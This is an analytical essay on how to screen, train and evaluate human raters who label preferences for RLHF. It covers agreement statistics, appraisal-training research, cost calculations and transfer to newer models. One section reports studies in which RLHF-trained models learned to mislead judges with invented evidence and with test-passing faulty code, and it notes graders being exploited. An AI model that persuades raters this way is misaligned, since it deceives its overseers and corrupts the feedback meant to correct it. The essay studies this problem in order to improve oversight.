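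3. During the job, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, because ambiguities are hard to spot once you know the story.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement, and could show raters the cases on which they had disagreed.
5. The researchers also held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and dismissed the weakest raters.

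The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but gave no fixed rules for trading one against another. Raters would learn how to make those trade-offs "through practice and feedback". So the researchers relied on examples to teach the part of the target hypothesis that they couldn't write down. They don't describe a method for working out which comparisons would teach the most.

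Later projects prepared raters in other ways. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work, and the first could reply. The guidelines told raters to mark a summary down for leaving out important information and for including small details, which is a direct instruction not to reward length.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the screening test OpenAI used to choose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, and the researchers wanted an average score of about 6 out of 7. Lastly, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive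 text. Those who passed went through onboarding, received written instructions and could ask questions in a chat room.

Screening of this kind seems to have become common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria, agreement with other raters and with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers promoting the raters who agree with them most to "super raters".

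The developers' own accounts are four to seven years old, and their practice may have changed. The more recent *How Humans Help LLMs* describes expert checks as the industry's main method of quality control at present. It also lists tasks with known answers hidden among the real ones, measures of agreement, and retraining with updated guidelines when labels fall short. But it warns that these methods suit preference labels poorly, because most comparisons have no true label. Developers can't judge a rater by the finished chatbot either, since its performance depends on many raters' labels and becomes known only much later.

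### What agreement rates measure

Developers usually report the quality of their raters' work as an agreement rate, but the people being compared differ from one published rate to another. With two options and no ties, guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Project | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | A rater and a researcher, on one model's summaries | 77% |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers, on the same model's summaries | 73% |
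| Reddit summaries | Two researchers who had discussed the comparison | about 95% |
| Reddit summaries | Two raters, on the training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who had passed the screening test | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who had not taken it | 77% |

Second-hand figures for rater agreement need care. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives 76% agreement among OpenAI's raters and 63% among Anthropic's, but the OpenAI figure doesn't match either of the InstructGPT figures. The two companies also selected raters differently, as Anthropic looked for good writers, hoping they would also be good judges.

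How often two raters agree does not determine how accurate they are. If two equally good raters err independently and agree 72% of the time, each is right 83% of the time. But two raters would also agree 72% of the time if each independently chose the longer output in 83% of comparisons, whatever its quality. If the longer output were better in 60% of comparisons, each would be right only 57% of the time.

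Comparing raters with researchers reveals only the raters' habits the researchers don't share. The researchers were also an uncertain standard, since they agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the raters. After discussion, they agreed about 95% of the time, perhaps because one had noticed something the other had missed or because one gave in.

A test by Stiennon and colleagues also suggests that raters can still favour longer summaries after training. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the two versions. People chose the edited version 84% of the time overall, but only 76% of the time when the edit had shortened the summary. The reward model chose it 83% of the time overall and 63% of the time when it was shorter. Edits that shortened summaries may have improved them less, which would explain part of both drops, but the reward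 model's drop is more than twice as large. A plausible explanation is that the raters slightly favoured length and the reward model learned to favour it more strongly. The raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, but that figure could not have revealed such a bias.

A label's accuracy also depends on what the developer asked for. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who preferred a helpful answer with a small factual error could therefore be right in the first task and wrong in the second, even if raters agreed with each other equally often in both.

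Testing the finished AI system on the same raters doesn't solve the problem. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous" because a good result shows that the system has learned to please those raters, possibly by exploiting quirks in how they label.

### Why the records can't isolate training

On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement with the researchers rose from between 17 and 28 in the 2019 project to about 50 in the 2020 project. The later project prepared raters better, but it also gave them two options instead of four, used different outputs and dismissed raters who did badly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better preparation.

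Dismissing raters can produce a large gain in average agreement with the researchers even if nobody learns anything. If half of a group agree with the researchers 65% of the time and the other half 85%, the average is 75%. Dismissing the first half raises it to 85%.

The InstructGPT figures are just as hard to interpret. Raters who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another more often than those who had passed it. This difference doesn't show that screening was useless, because the two groups may have judged different outputs, and the test selected partly for sensitivity to harmful text. It also doesn't show what onboarding achieved.

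The same paper reports that reward models trained on labels from four fifths of the raters predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training data. The raters evidently had similar preferences, but that similarity may have existed before OpenAI hired and trained them.

A developer could test the effect of feedback at little cost by randomly choosing which new raters receive it during their first week. All the raters would then label the same comparisons, and the developer would not dismiss anyone until the test was over.

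### Training people who appraise employees

Managers who score employees make some errors that raters of AI outputs could make too. One is halo, in which a strong impression of one quality raises the scores for all the others. Another is leniency, or scoring everyone too high. Early training programmes warned managers about these errors. This made the errors less common but did little to improve accuracy, because a manager who knows that uniformly high scores look suspicious can spread them out without observing anyone more closely. Similarly, a rater who has only heard that people overvalue long answers may start to choose short ones regardless of quality.

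In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training, which gives all raters the same standard. The trainer defines each quality, such as leadership, and describes behaviour that deserves a low, middling or high score. The trainees watch a video of someone at work, score that person's performance and compare their scores. The trainer then gives the target score and explains it. In experiments, a session often takes less than an hour.

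Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared frame-of-reference training with training about errors, training in the qualities to be scored, and training in how to observe behaviour. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the review with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) describes an individual trial in which the 174 participants who had the training gave more accurate ratings.

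Roch and colleagues found one of the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy, which measures whether a rater's scores rise and fall with the target scores. Suppose the target scores for three employees are 2, 3 and 4, and a rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. Every score is one point too high, but the ranking and the differences between employees are correct. The gain in this measure is encouraging for preference labels, which record only which output is better.

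"Accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to scores that experts agreed on, so the gains show that people learned the experts' standard, including any mistakes in it.

*Rater training*, a later study, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately against a more demanding control group. Practice at rating made people more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. Lessons about the standard itself raised agreement among raters without making them more accurate than the control group. These results suggest that a developer should spend more of the training time on practice comparisons with feedback than on explaining the guidelines. According to the study, earlier trials had weak control groups, which could make the gains in the two reviews look larger than they were.

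*Frame of reference rater training issues* (2003) reports that training could still improve accuracy when people gave their ratings two weeks later. Trained people also recalled more of the behaviour they had seen, but the quality of their recall didn't necessarily improve unless they had also practised observing. Raters who miss errors in AI outputs may need similar practice.

Professionals may gain less than novices. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. With about two dozen surgeons in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Surgeons also probably share a standard for a good knot already, which would leave less for training to add.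 If so, training should help most where raters start without a shared standard, as many do when they first compare chatbot answers.

### What teaching costs and what it is worth

Time that raters spend on lessons is time they don't spend labelling, so a developer has to compare better labels with more labels. For random error, the value of a label is roughly proportional to

$$(2p-1)^2$$

where p is the chance that the label is right. The factor 2p − 1 is the first section's 1 − 2ε, by which random flips shrink the signal, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of that shrinkage.

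Suppose that teaching raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. The value of a label then rises from 0.16 to 0.31. If raters spend a share f of their time being taught, they produce 1 − f times as many labels, each worth 1.96 times as much. Teaching is worthwhile as long as (1 − f) × 1.96 is greater than 1, so it can take up to 49% of their time. The table shows the same calculation for other gains in accuracy.

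| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Untaught labels that one taught label is worth | Most time that teaching can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 6.8 | 85% |
| 70% | 72% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 70% | 78% | 2.0 | 49% |
| 85% | 93% | 1.5 | 34% |

Majority voting also raised the accuracy of the three raters in the previous section from 70% to 78%, but it is more expensive because it takes three labels per comparison. In practice, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers by a similar amount, from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred to cover more comparisons.

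The cost of teaching raters also includes experts' time. Suppose that 40 raters work 100 hours each, including five hours of lessons, so that the lessons take 200 hours in total. Five experts each spend ten minutes on each of the 100 comparisons in the teaching set, which takes 83 hours. If an expert's hour costs five times as much as a rater's, the programme costs as much as 617 hours of rating, or 15% of the budget. Teaching would pay for itself if it raised accuracy from 70% to just under 72%. But if each rater left after ten hours, the programme would cost more than all the labelling.

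Lessons also take more time if their effects fade and raters have to repeat them. Repeating the five-hour lesson every two weeks would take about 6% of a full-time rater's hours. It would take half the hours of someone who works five hours a week, and even a gain from 70% to 78% would not quite justify that.

Doubling the value of each label may still improve the reward model only slightly. In the project on Reddit summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Better labels might raise it by less, because they don't add new outputs for the model to learn from. On the other hand, the researchers measured accuracy against raters' labels, so when a rater made a mistake, a correct prediction by the reward model was counted as wrong.

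In that project, discarding the labels that raters felt less sure about made the reward model worse, and leaving out the raters who agreed less with others didn't help. A developer who can't teach every rater should therefore probably keep the labels of those who weren't taught, unless their errors follow a pattern.

The break-even shares in the table don't apply to systematic error, because collecting more labels doesn't correct it. In the first section's example, teaching raised the better output's share of labels from 40% to 64%. A thousand labels collected before the lesson would almost certainly rank the two outputs wrongly, while 100 collected after it would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. The lesson would therefore be worthwhile even if it took nine tenths of the raters' time, leaving enough for only 100 labels instead of 1,000.

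## Whether the gains carry to new comparisons

The break-even calculations for teaching assume that a rater who improves during a lesson will also do better on the comparisons the developer needs labelled. Those comparisons involve different requests from those in the lesson and arrive over weeks or months, and many come from a newer version of the chatbot, which the developer trained partly on the raters' own labels. Psychologists call it transfer when a gain carries over despite such changes. For preference labels, transfer has five steps.

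| Step | What changes after the lesson | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| New items | The comparisons, but not the topic | Image sorters improved on unseen images, and raters in the delivery game followed their rule on a new map |
| New topics | The subject or task | One experiment on preferences, in which one of two lessons carried over |
| Later days | The time since the lesson | Gains after two weeks among people who appraise others' work, but no known trial with preference raters |
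| A newer model | The AI system that wrote the outputs | No known trial of teaching |
| The reward model | What the labels are used for | Small grid worlds only, with mixed results |

The losses multiply, so if each of the first four steps keeps four fifths of the gain that reaches it, an 8-point gain in accuracy shrinks to 3.3 points. A rater who started at 70% then ends up at 73.3%, and the lessons are worth at most 26% of the rater's time, instead of 49% if the full gain carried over.

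### From a delivery van to a spaceship

The most direct evidence on new topics comes from a follow-up experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants had the same lessons as before, in the delivery game, on choosing by partial return or by regret. They then learned a second game and immediately judged 50 pairs of clips from it. In this game, a spaceship flies across a grid to reach the Earth, which earns 50 points. An ordinary move loses 5 points and a move through an asteroid field loses 15. A gold nugget adds 3, junk takes away 1, and hitting a sheep, which also appears in the delivery game, takes away 100. The control group learned both games but no rule for choosing. Each group had 10 people.

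| Lesson | Game judged | Conformity, control | Conformity, trained | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Delivery | 53.7% | 75.5% | worse |
| Partial return | Spaceship | 60.0% | 86.3% | better |
| Regret | Delivery | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
| Regret | Spaceship | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |

The lesson in partial return carried over with no visible loss. The researchers' main test measures how well the rule predicts the labels, and the difference from the control group had a p-value below 0.01. Their second test, on conformity itself, gave a p-value of 0.049, which is hard to reconcile with a 26-point gap in up to 500 labels per group. That test counts label by label, so such a gap should give a p-value far below 0.001. The gap is also large enough to be convincing if we count people instead of labels.

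But the second game closely resembles the first. Both have a grid, a destination, a fatal obstacle and a points penalty for every move, so "add up the points so far" works the same way in both. As in the first experiment, part of the gain may also come from the question, which mentioned the quantity people had practised. For a rater of chatbot answers, a comparable step would be from checking doses in medical answers to checking dates in historical ones. Going from checking doses to judging the logic of an argument would be a much bigger step.

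Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret lesson failed to carry over because people were tired after learning a hard calculation and then a new game. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group, and rated their own skill at the calculation at 4.6, compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, and neither had appeared in the original experiment, where people stayed with one game. These differences support the explanation, but 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. The reported comparison is also with the other trained group rather than the control group, and there is no evidence that the people who felt most tired were the ones who broke the rule.

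The researchers also point out that untrained people already chose by regret most of the time, which left less room for improvement. This can't fully explain the result either, since 27% of the control group's choices still went against regret, and the partial-return group reached 86% on its own rule. A simpler explanation is that people judge regret about as well by intuition as by calculation. Calculating the most a spaceship could still earn requires finding its best route through the asteroids, and someone who does this imperfectly may do no better than someone who just looks at the map. The original gain of 7 points was also within the margin of error for groups of ten, so there may have been little to carry over. A control group with an equally long lesson on something irrelevant would test the fatigue explanation. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition.

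The learned reward improved in the spaceship game after both lessons, even though the regret lesson had not changed conformity. As in the earlier experiments, this may be noise. The improvement could also be real, because the same share of errors does more harm when the errors are systematic, for instance if every error comes from overvaluing gold nuggets.

Quiz scores at the end of a lesson may be a poor predictor of how closely raters follow the rule later. In the original experiment, everyone in the partial-return group scored the same on the last six practice pairs, so those scores could not predict who would follow the rule afterwards. In the regret group, the scores had a correlation of −0.14 with later conformity, but with only ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a real link.

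### Varied examples, mixed order and memorised cases

Psychologists have studied how people extend categories to new cases since the 1960s, mostly using pictures and single sessions. In 1968, Posner and Keele taught people to sort patterns of nine dots, each a distorted copy of one of a few originals that the learners never saw. People who learned from strongly distorted copies found the learning harder, but they were better at sorting new patterns that were even more distorted. Raters may therefore do well during a lesson made only of clear, typical comparisons but be badly prepared for less clear ones. This conflicts with the approach of Patil and colleagues, whose idealised lessons leave out the exceptions. Varied examples are probably better than idealised ones unless raters will label the same kind of material they were taught on.

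The order of examples matters too. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people six paintings by each of 12 artists. Half of the artists had their six paintings shown in a row, and the other half had theirs mixed with other artists' work. People were clearly better at naming the artist of a new painting if they had studied that artist's work in mixed order, yet most believed that seeing the paintings in a row had helped at least as much. Mixing puts different artists next to each other, so the learner sees what distinguishes them. A comparison already provides some of that contrast by setting two outputs side by side. A teacher can add more by varying the flaw from one comparison to the next, such as a false date, then padding, then an ignored instruction, instead of giving ten false dates in a row. Because most people in the study misjudged which order helped them, raters' opinions of a lesson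 would be a poor guide to whether this works.

Even people who know a rule rely on remembered cases. In 1991, Allen and Brooks gave people an explicit rule for sorting imaginary animals and let them practise. Afterwards, people often misclassified new animals that looked like a practised animal from the other category, although the rule gave the right answer. Similarly, a rater who has learned from one example that the cautious answer about a drug was better may choose the cautious answer about the next drug even when the other answer is better. Pairs of examples with the same topic and opposite verdicts should weaken this reliance on resemblance.

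STRICT, Singla and colleagues' algorithm for choosing examples, doesn't account for learners memorising cases. It assumes that the learner holds one rule from a list, so it treats two examples as interchangeable if they contradict the same rules by the same margins, whatever their topics. A lesson could therefore be entirely about medicine. When several examples score equally, the teacher can choose one on a topic the lesson hasn't covered, without making the lesson any worse by the algorithm's measure.

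### Why a newer model is the hard case

Reward models become less accurate when the outputs they score change. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers collected preference labels in batches and retrained the reward model after each one. On later batches, the existing reward models predicted raters' choices only 55% to 60% of the time in static chats and 50% to 55% in interactive ones (guessing would give 50%). One version reached 74% and 67% on a new batch after training on data that included it. The requests and raters may also have changed between batches. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) likewise reports that a reward model gets much worse at telling good answers from bad after further training changes the chatbot's answers. People generalise better than reward models in many tasks, but nobody seems to have measured how well raters apply a lesson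 from one model's outputs to the next model's.

Part of the problem is that similar answers are harder for a reward model to rank. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes reward models retrained on new labels every week, reports that their accuracy was highest when raters had called one answer "significantly better" and fell steadily as the two answers became more alike. If a chatbot makes fewer obvious mistakes as it improves, more of its comparisons will be between similar answers.

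The larger part of the problem is that training selects for errors that raters miss. Suppose that, after a lesson, raters catch 90% of factual errors but only 40% of errors in reasoning, and that the two kinds are equally common in the chatbot's bad answers. The raters then catch 65% of bad answers. If training removes the kinds of answer they reject and leaves the rest, 35 of every 100 bad answers survive, and 30 of those contain errors in reasoning. The raters are as skilled as before, but they now catch only 47% of the bad answers. The chatbot gives fewer bad answers, partly because of the lesson, but the raters need a different lesson.

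Strong training can even reverse the benefit. Training weights an output with reward r by $e^{\beta r}$, so, as Shapira and colleagues show, rare answers with very high rewards can dominate as the training pressure β grows. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct and score 1. Of the flawed half, 95% score 0, but 5% are so persuasive that they score 3.

| Training pressure | Weight of a correct answer | Average weight of a flawed answer | Share of flawed answers after training |
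|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| β = 1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| β = 2 | 7.4 | 21.1 | 74% |

Moderate training makes flawed answers less common, but harder training makes them the majority, even though the reward is the same and favours correct answers on average. A test on held-out comparisons from the original chatbot would not reveal this problem, because raters whose choices follow these scores would pick the correct answer 70% of the time, whichever β the developer later used.

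### Models that became better at convincing raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how people's judgements change when a model has been trained against a reward of this kind. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes for each program. Both groups judged single outputs rather than comparisons, had warm-up examples, and earned more for correct decisions.

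For the questions, the reward came from either a specialised model of human judgement or a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. After the models were trained, people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

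| Task and reward | People's errors before | People's errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the results there aren't caused by the questions becoming harder. People used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the results either. Between 71% and 90% of people, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model's training than before it.

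How the outputs changed matters more to a teacher than the averages. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contained contradictions, and the faulty programs usually failed the first test a person wrote. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and quoted invented evidence. The faulty programs passed every test people tried, were harder to read, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people looked for first. A lesson based on the earlier outputs would have taught people to look for contradictions and obvious mistakes, which were less common after training.

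Later work casts doubt on how naturally this happened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had seen only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from that text. The reward model had seen none of the passage. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can only make the model more persuasive.

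Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three settings with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave the whole passage to both the model and the judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

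*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that training software commonly cuts texts short. They add that a judge without the passage stands in for people who have no time to check a long document. Cutting texts short may be common, but that doesn't make the setup a good model of careful practice. Their second point is fair, and it helps show when teaching could work. When labels carry information about correctness, models can earn reward by being right, and the repeat experiment suggests that they will. When raters can't check answers, models can earn reward only by persuading them. Teaching raters to check answers could let them judge correctness in some comparisons where they now can't, but teaching them the current signs of a bad answer can't do that.

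The measurements with people also remain valid, whatever caused the models to change. Once outputs have been selected for persuasiveness, people's accuracy on earlier outputs overstates how accurately they will judge the new ones.

### Keeping a lesson up to date

A developer could update the lesson whenever the model changes. Ye and Benton (2026) tried something similar in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, but with language models as both expert and learner. A weaker model learned to grade short stories or research plans as a stronger model, the expert, would, and a third model trained against the weaker model's grades. Within a few hundred training steps, those grades kept rising while the expert's ratings of the outputs fell. The researchers then paused training, collected new verdicts from the expert on the latest outputs, taught the grader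 again and resumed training.

The method of teaching the grader made a large difference. Putting five graded examples in its instructions was mostly ineffective, and the models being trained exploited these graders sooner than graders given written criteria. For stories, training with a grader given criteria produced up to 35% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, compared with 8% for an untaught grader. For research plans, the criteria gave no advantage. Retraining the grader on thousands of the expert's full explanations worked much better, and graders trained on the expert's scores alone were easier to exploit. Having the expert comment on outputs where the grader was inconsistent or disagreed most with the expert worked no better than choosing outputs at random.

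People learn differently from language models, so this is only a hint about raters. It suggests that explanations teach better than bare verdicts, that recent outputs make better examples than old ones, and that clever selection may bring only modest gains. The most useful new examples would be the current model's answers that raters approved and experts rejected. Replacing all 100 comparisons in the earlier example would take 83 hours of experts' time, too much to do every week, but replacing 20 would take 17 hours.

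### A trial that could settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign raters to three groups. One would learn from chosen examples and one from random examples, with the same number of examples and the same style of explanation. The third would spend the same time labelling without feedback, so that all three groups had equal practice and were equally tired. Everyone would then answer the same plain question, "Which answer is better?" The teacher would prepare several lessons for each taught group, because one confusing example can spoil a lesson that the whole group shares.

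After the lesson, raters would label held-out comparisons whose correct answers rest on facts or near-unanimous expert verdicts, half of them on topics the lesson didn't cover. They would label 40 comparisons from the current model and 40 from a newer one on the same day, then another 40 from each model four weeks later. Testing both models on both dates separates the effect of time from the effect of the model. If no newer model exists yet, the developer can imitate one by generating 64 answers to each request and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of selection also amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. But selection can only find persuasive answers that the current model already gives, and further training could produce new kinds.

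The number of raters depends on the difference the trial has to detect. For a standard test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent labels, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' accuracies. For 70% against 78%, that is about 470. But labels from one person aren't independent, because a careful rater tends to be right throughout. If each rater gives m labels and the correlation between them is ρ, the number has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, which means that raters' accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the factor is 2.95. Each group then needs about 1,390 labels, or 35 raters. If the correlation were 0.15, it would need 80.

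| Difference to detect | Independent labels per group | Raters per group, at 40 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% against 78% (taught or not) | 470 | 35 |
| 70% against 74% (half the gain survives) | 1,970 | 146 |
| 76% against 78% (random or chosen) | 6,950 | 512 |

With 35 raters per group and three minutes per comparison, the trial would take roughly 1,000 hours of raters' time, a quarter of the hours in the labelling project from the earlier cost example. It would show whether teaching works at all, but probably not whether choosing the examples adds anything, if random examples already bring three quarters of the gain. Collecting more labels from each rater would hardly help, since detecting that added benefit would take about 380 raters per group even at 200 labels each. Testing all raters before the lesson would help more, because the analysis could then subtract much of the difference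 between naturally careful and careless raters. If a quarter of the raters leave within four weeks, the trial would have to start with 47 per group to end with 35.

Last, the developer would train one reward model on each group's labels and compare the models on a separate set of expert verdicts. The raters would need to label more comparisons first, because 160 labels from each of 35 raters give only 5,600 per group, a small training set. Overall accuracy is an insensitive measure here. In OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. If two reward models disagree on a tenth of comparisons, detecting a difference that small would take about 6,500 expert verdicts.

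Detecting a gain takes far fewer comparisons when they are designed to expose a particular habit. For example, OpenAI's reward model chose the improved summary only 63% of the time when the improvement had made it shorter. If teaching raters about length raised that to 75%, about 230 such comparisons would be enough to detect the change.
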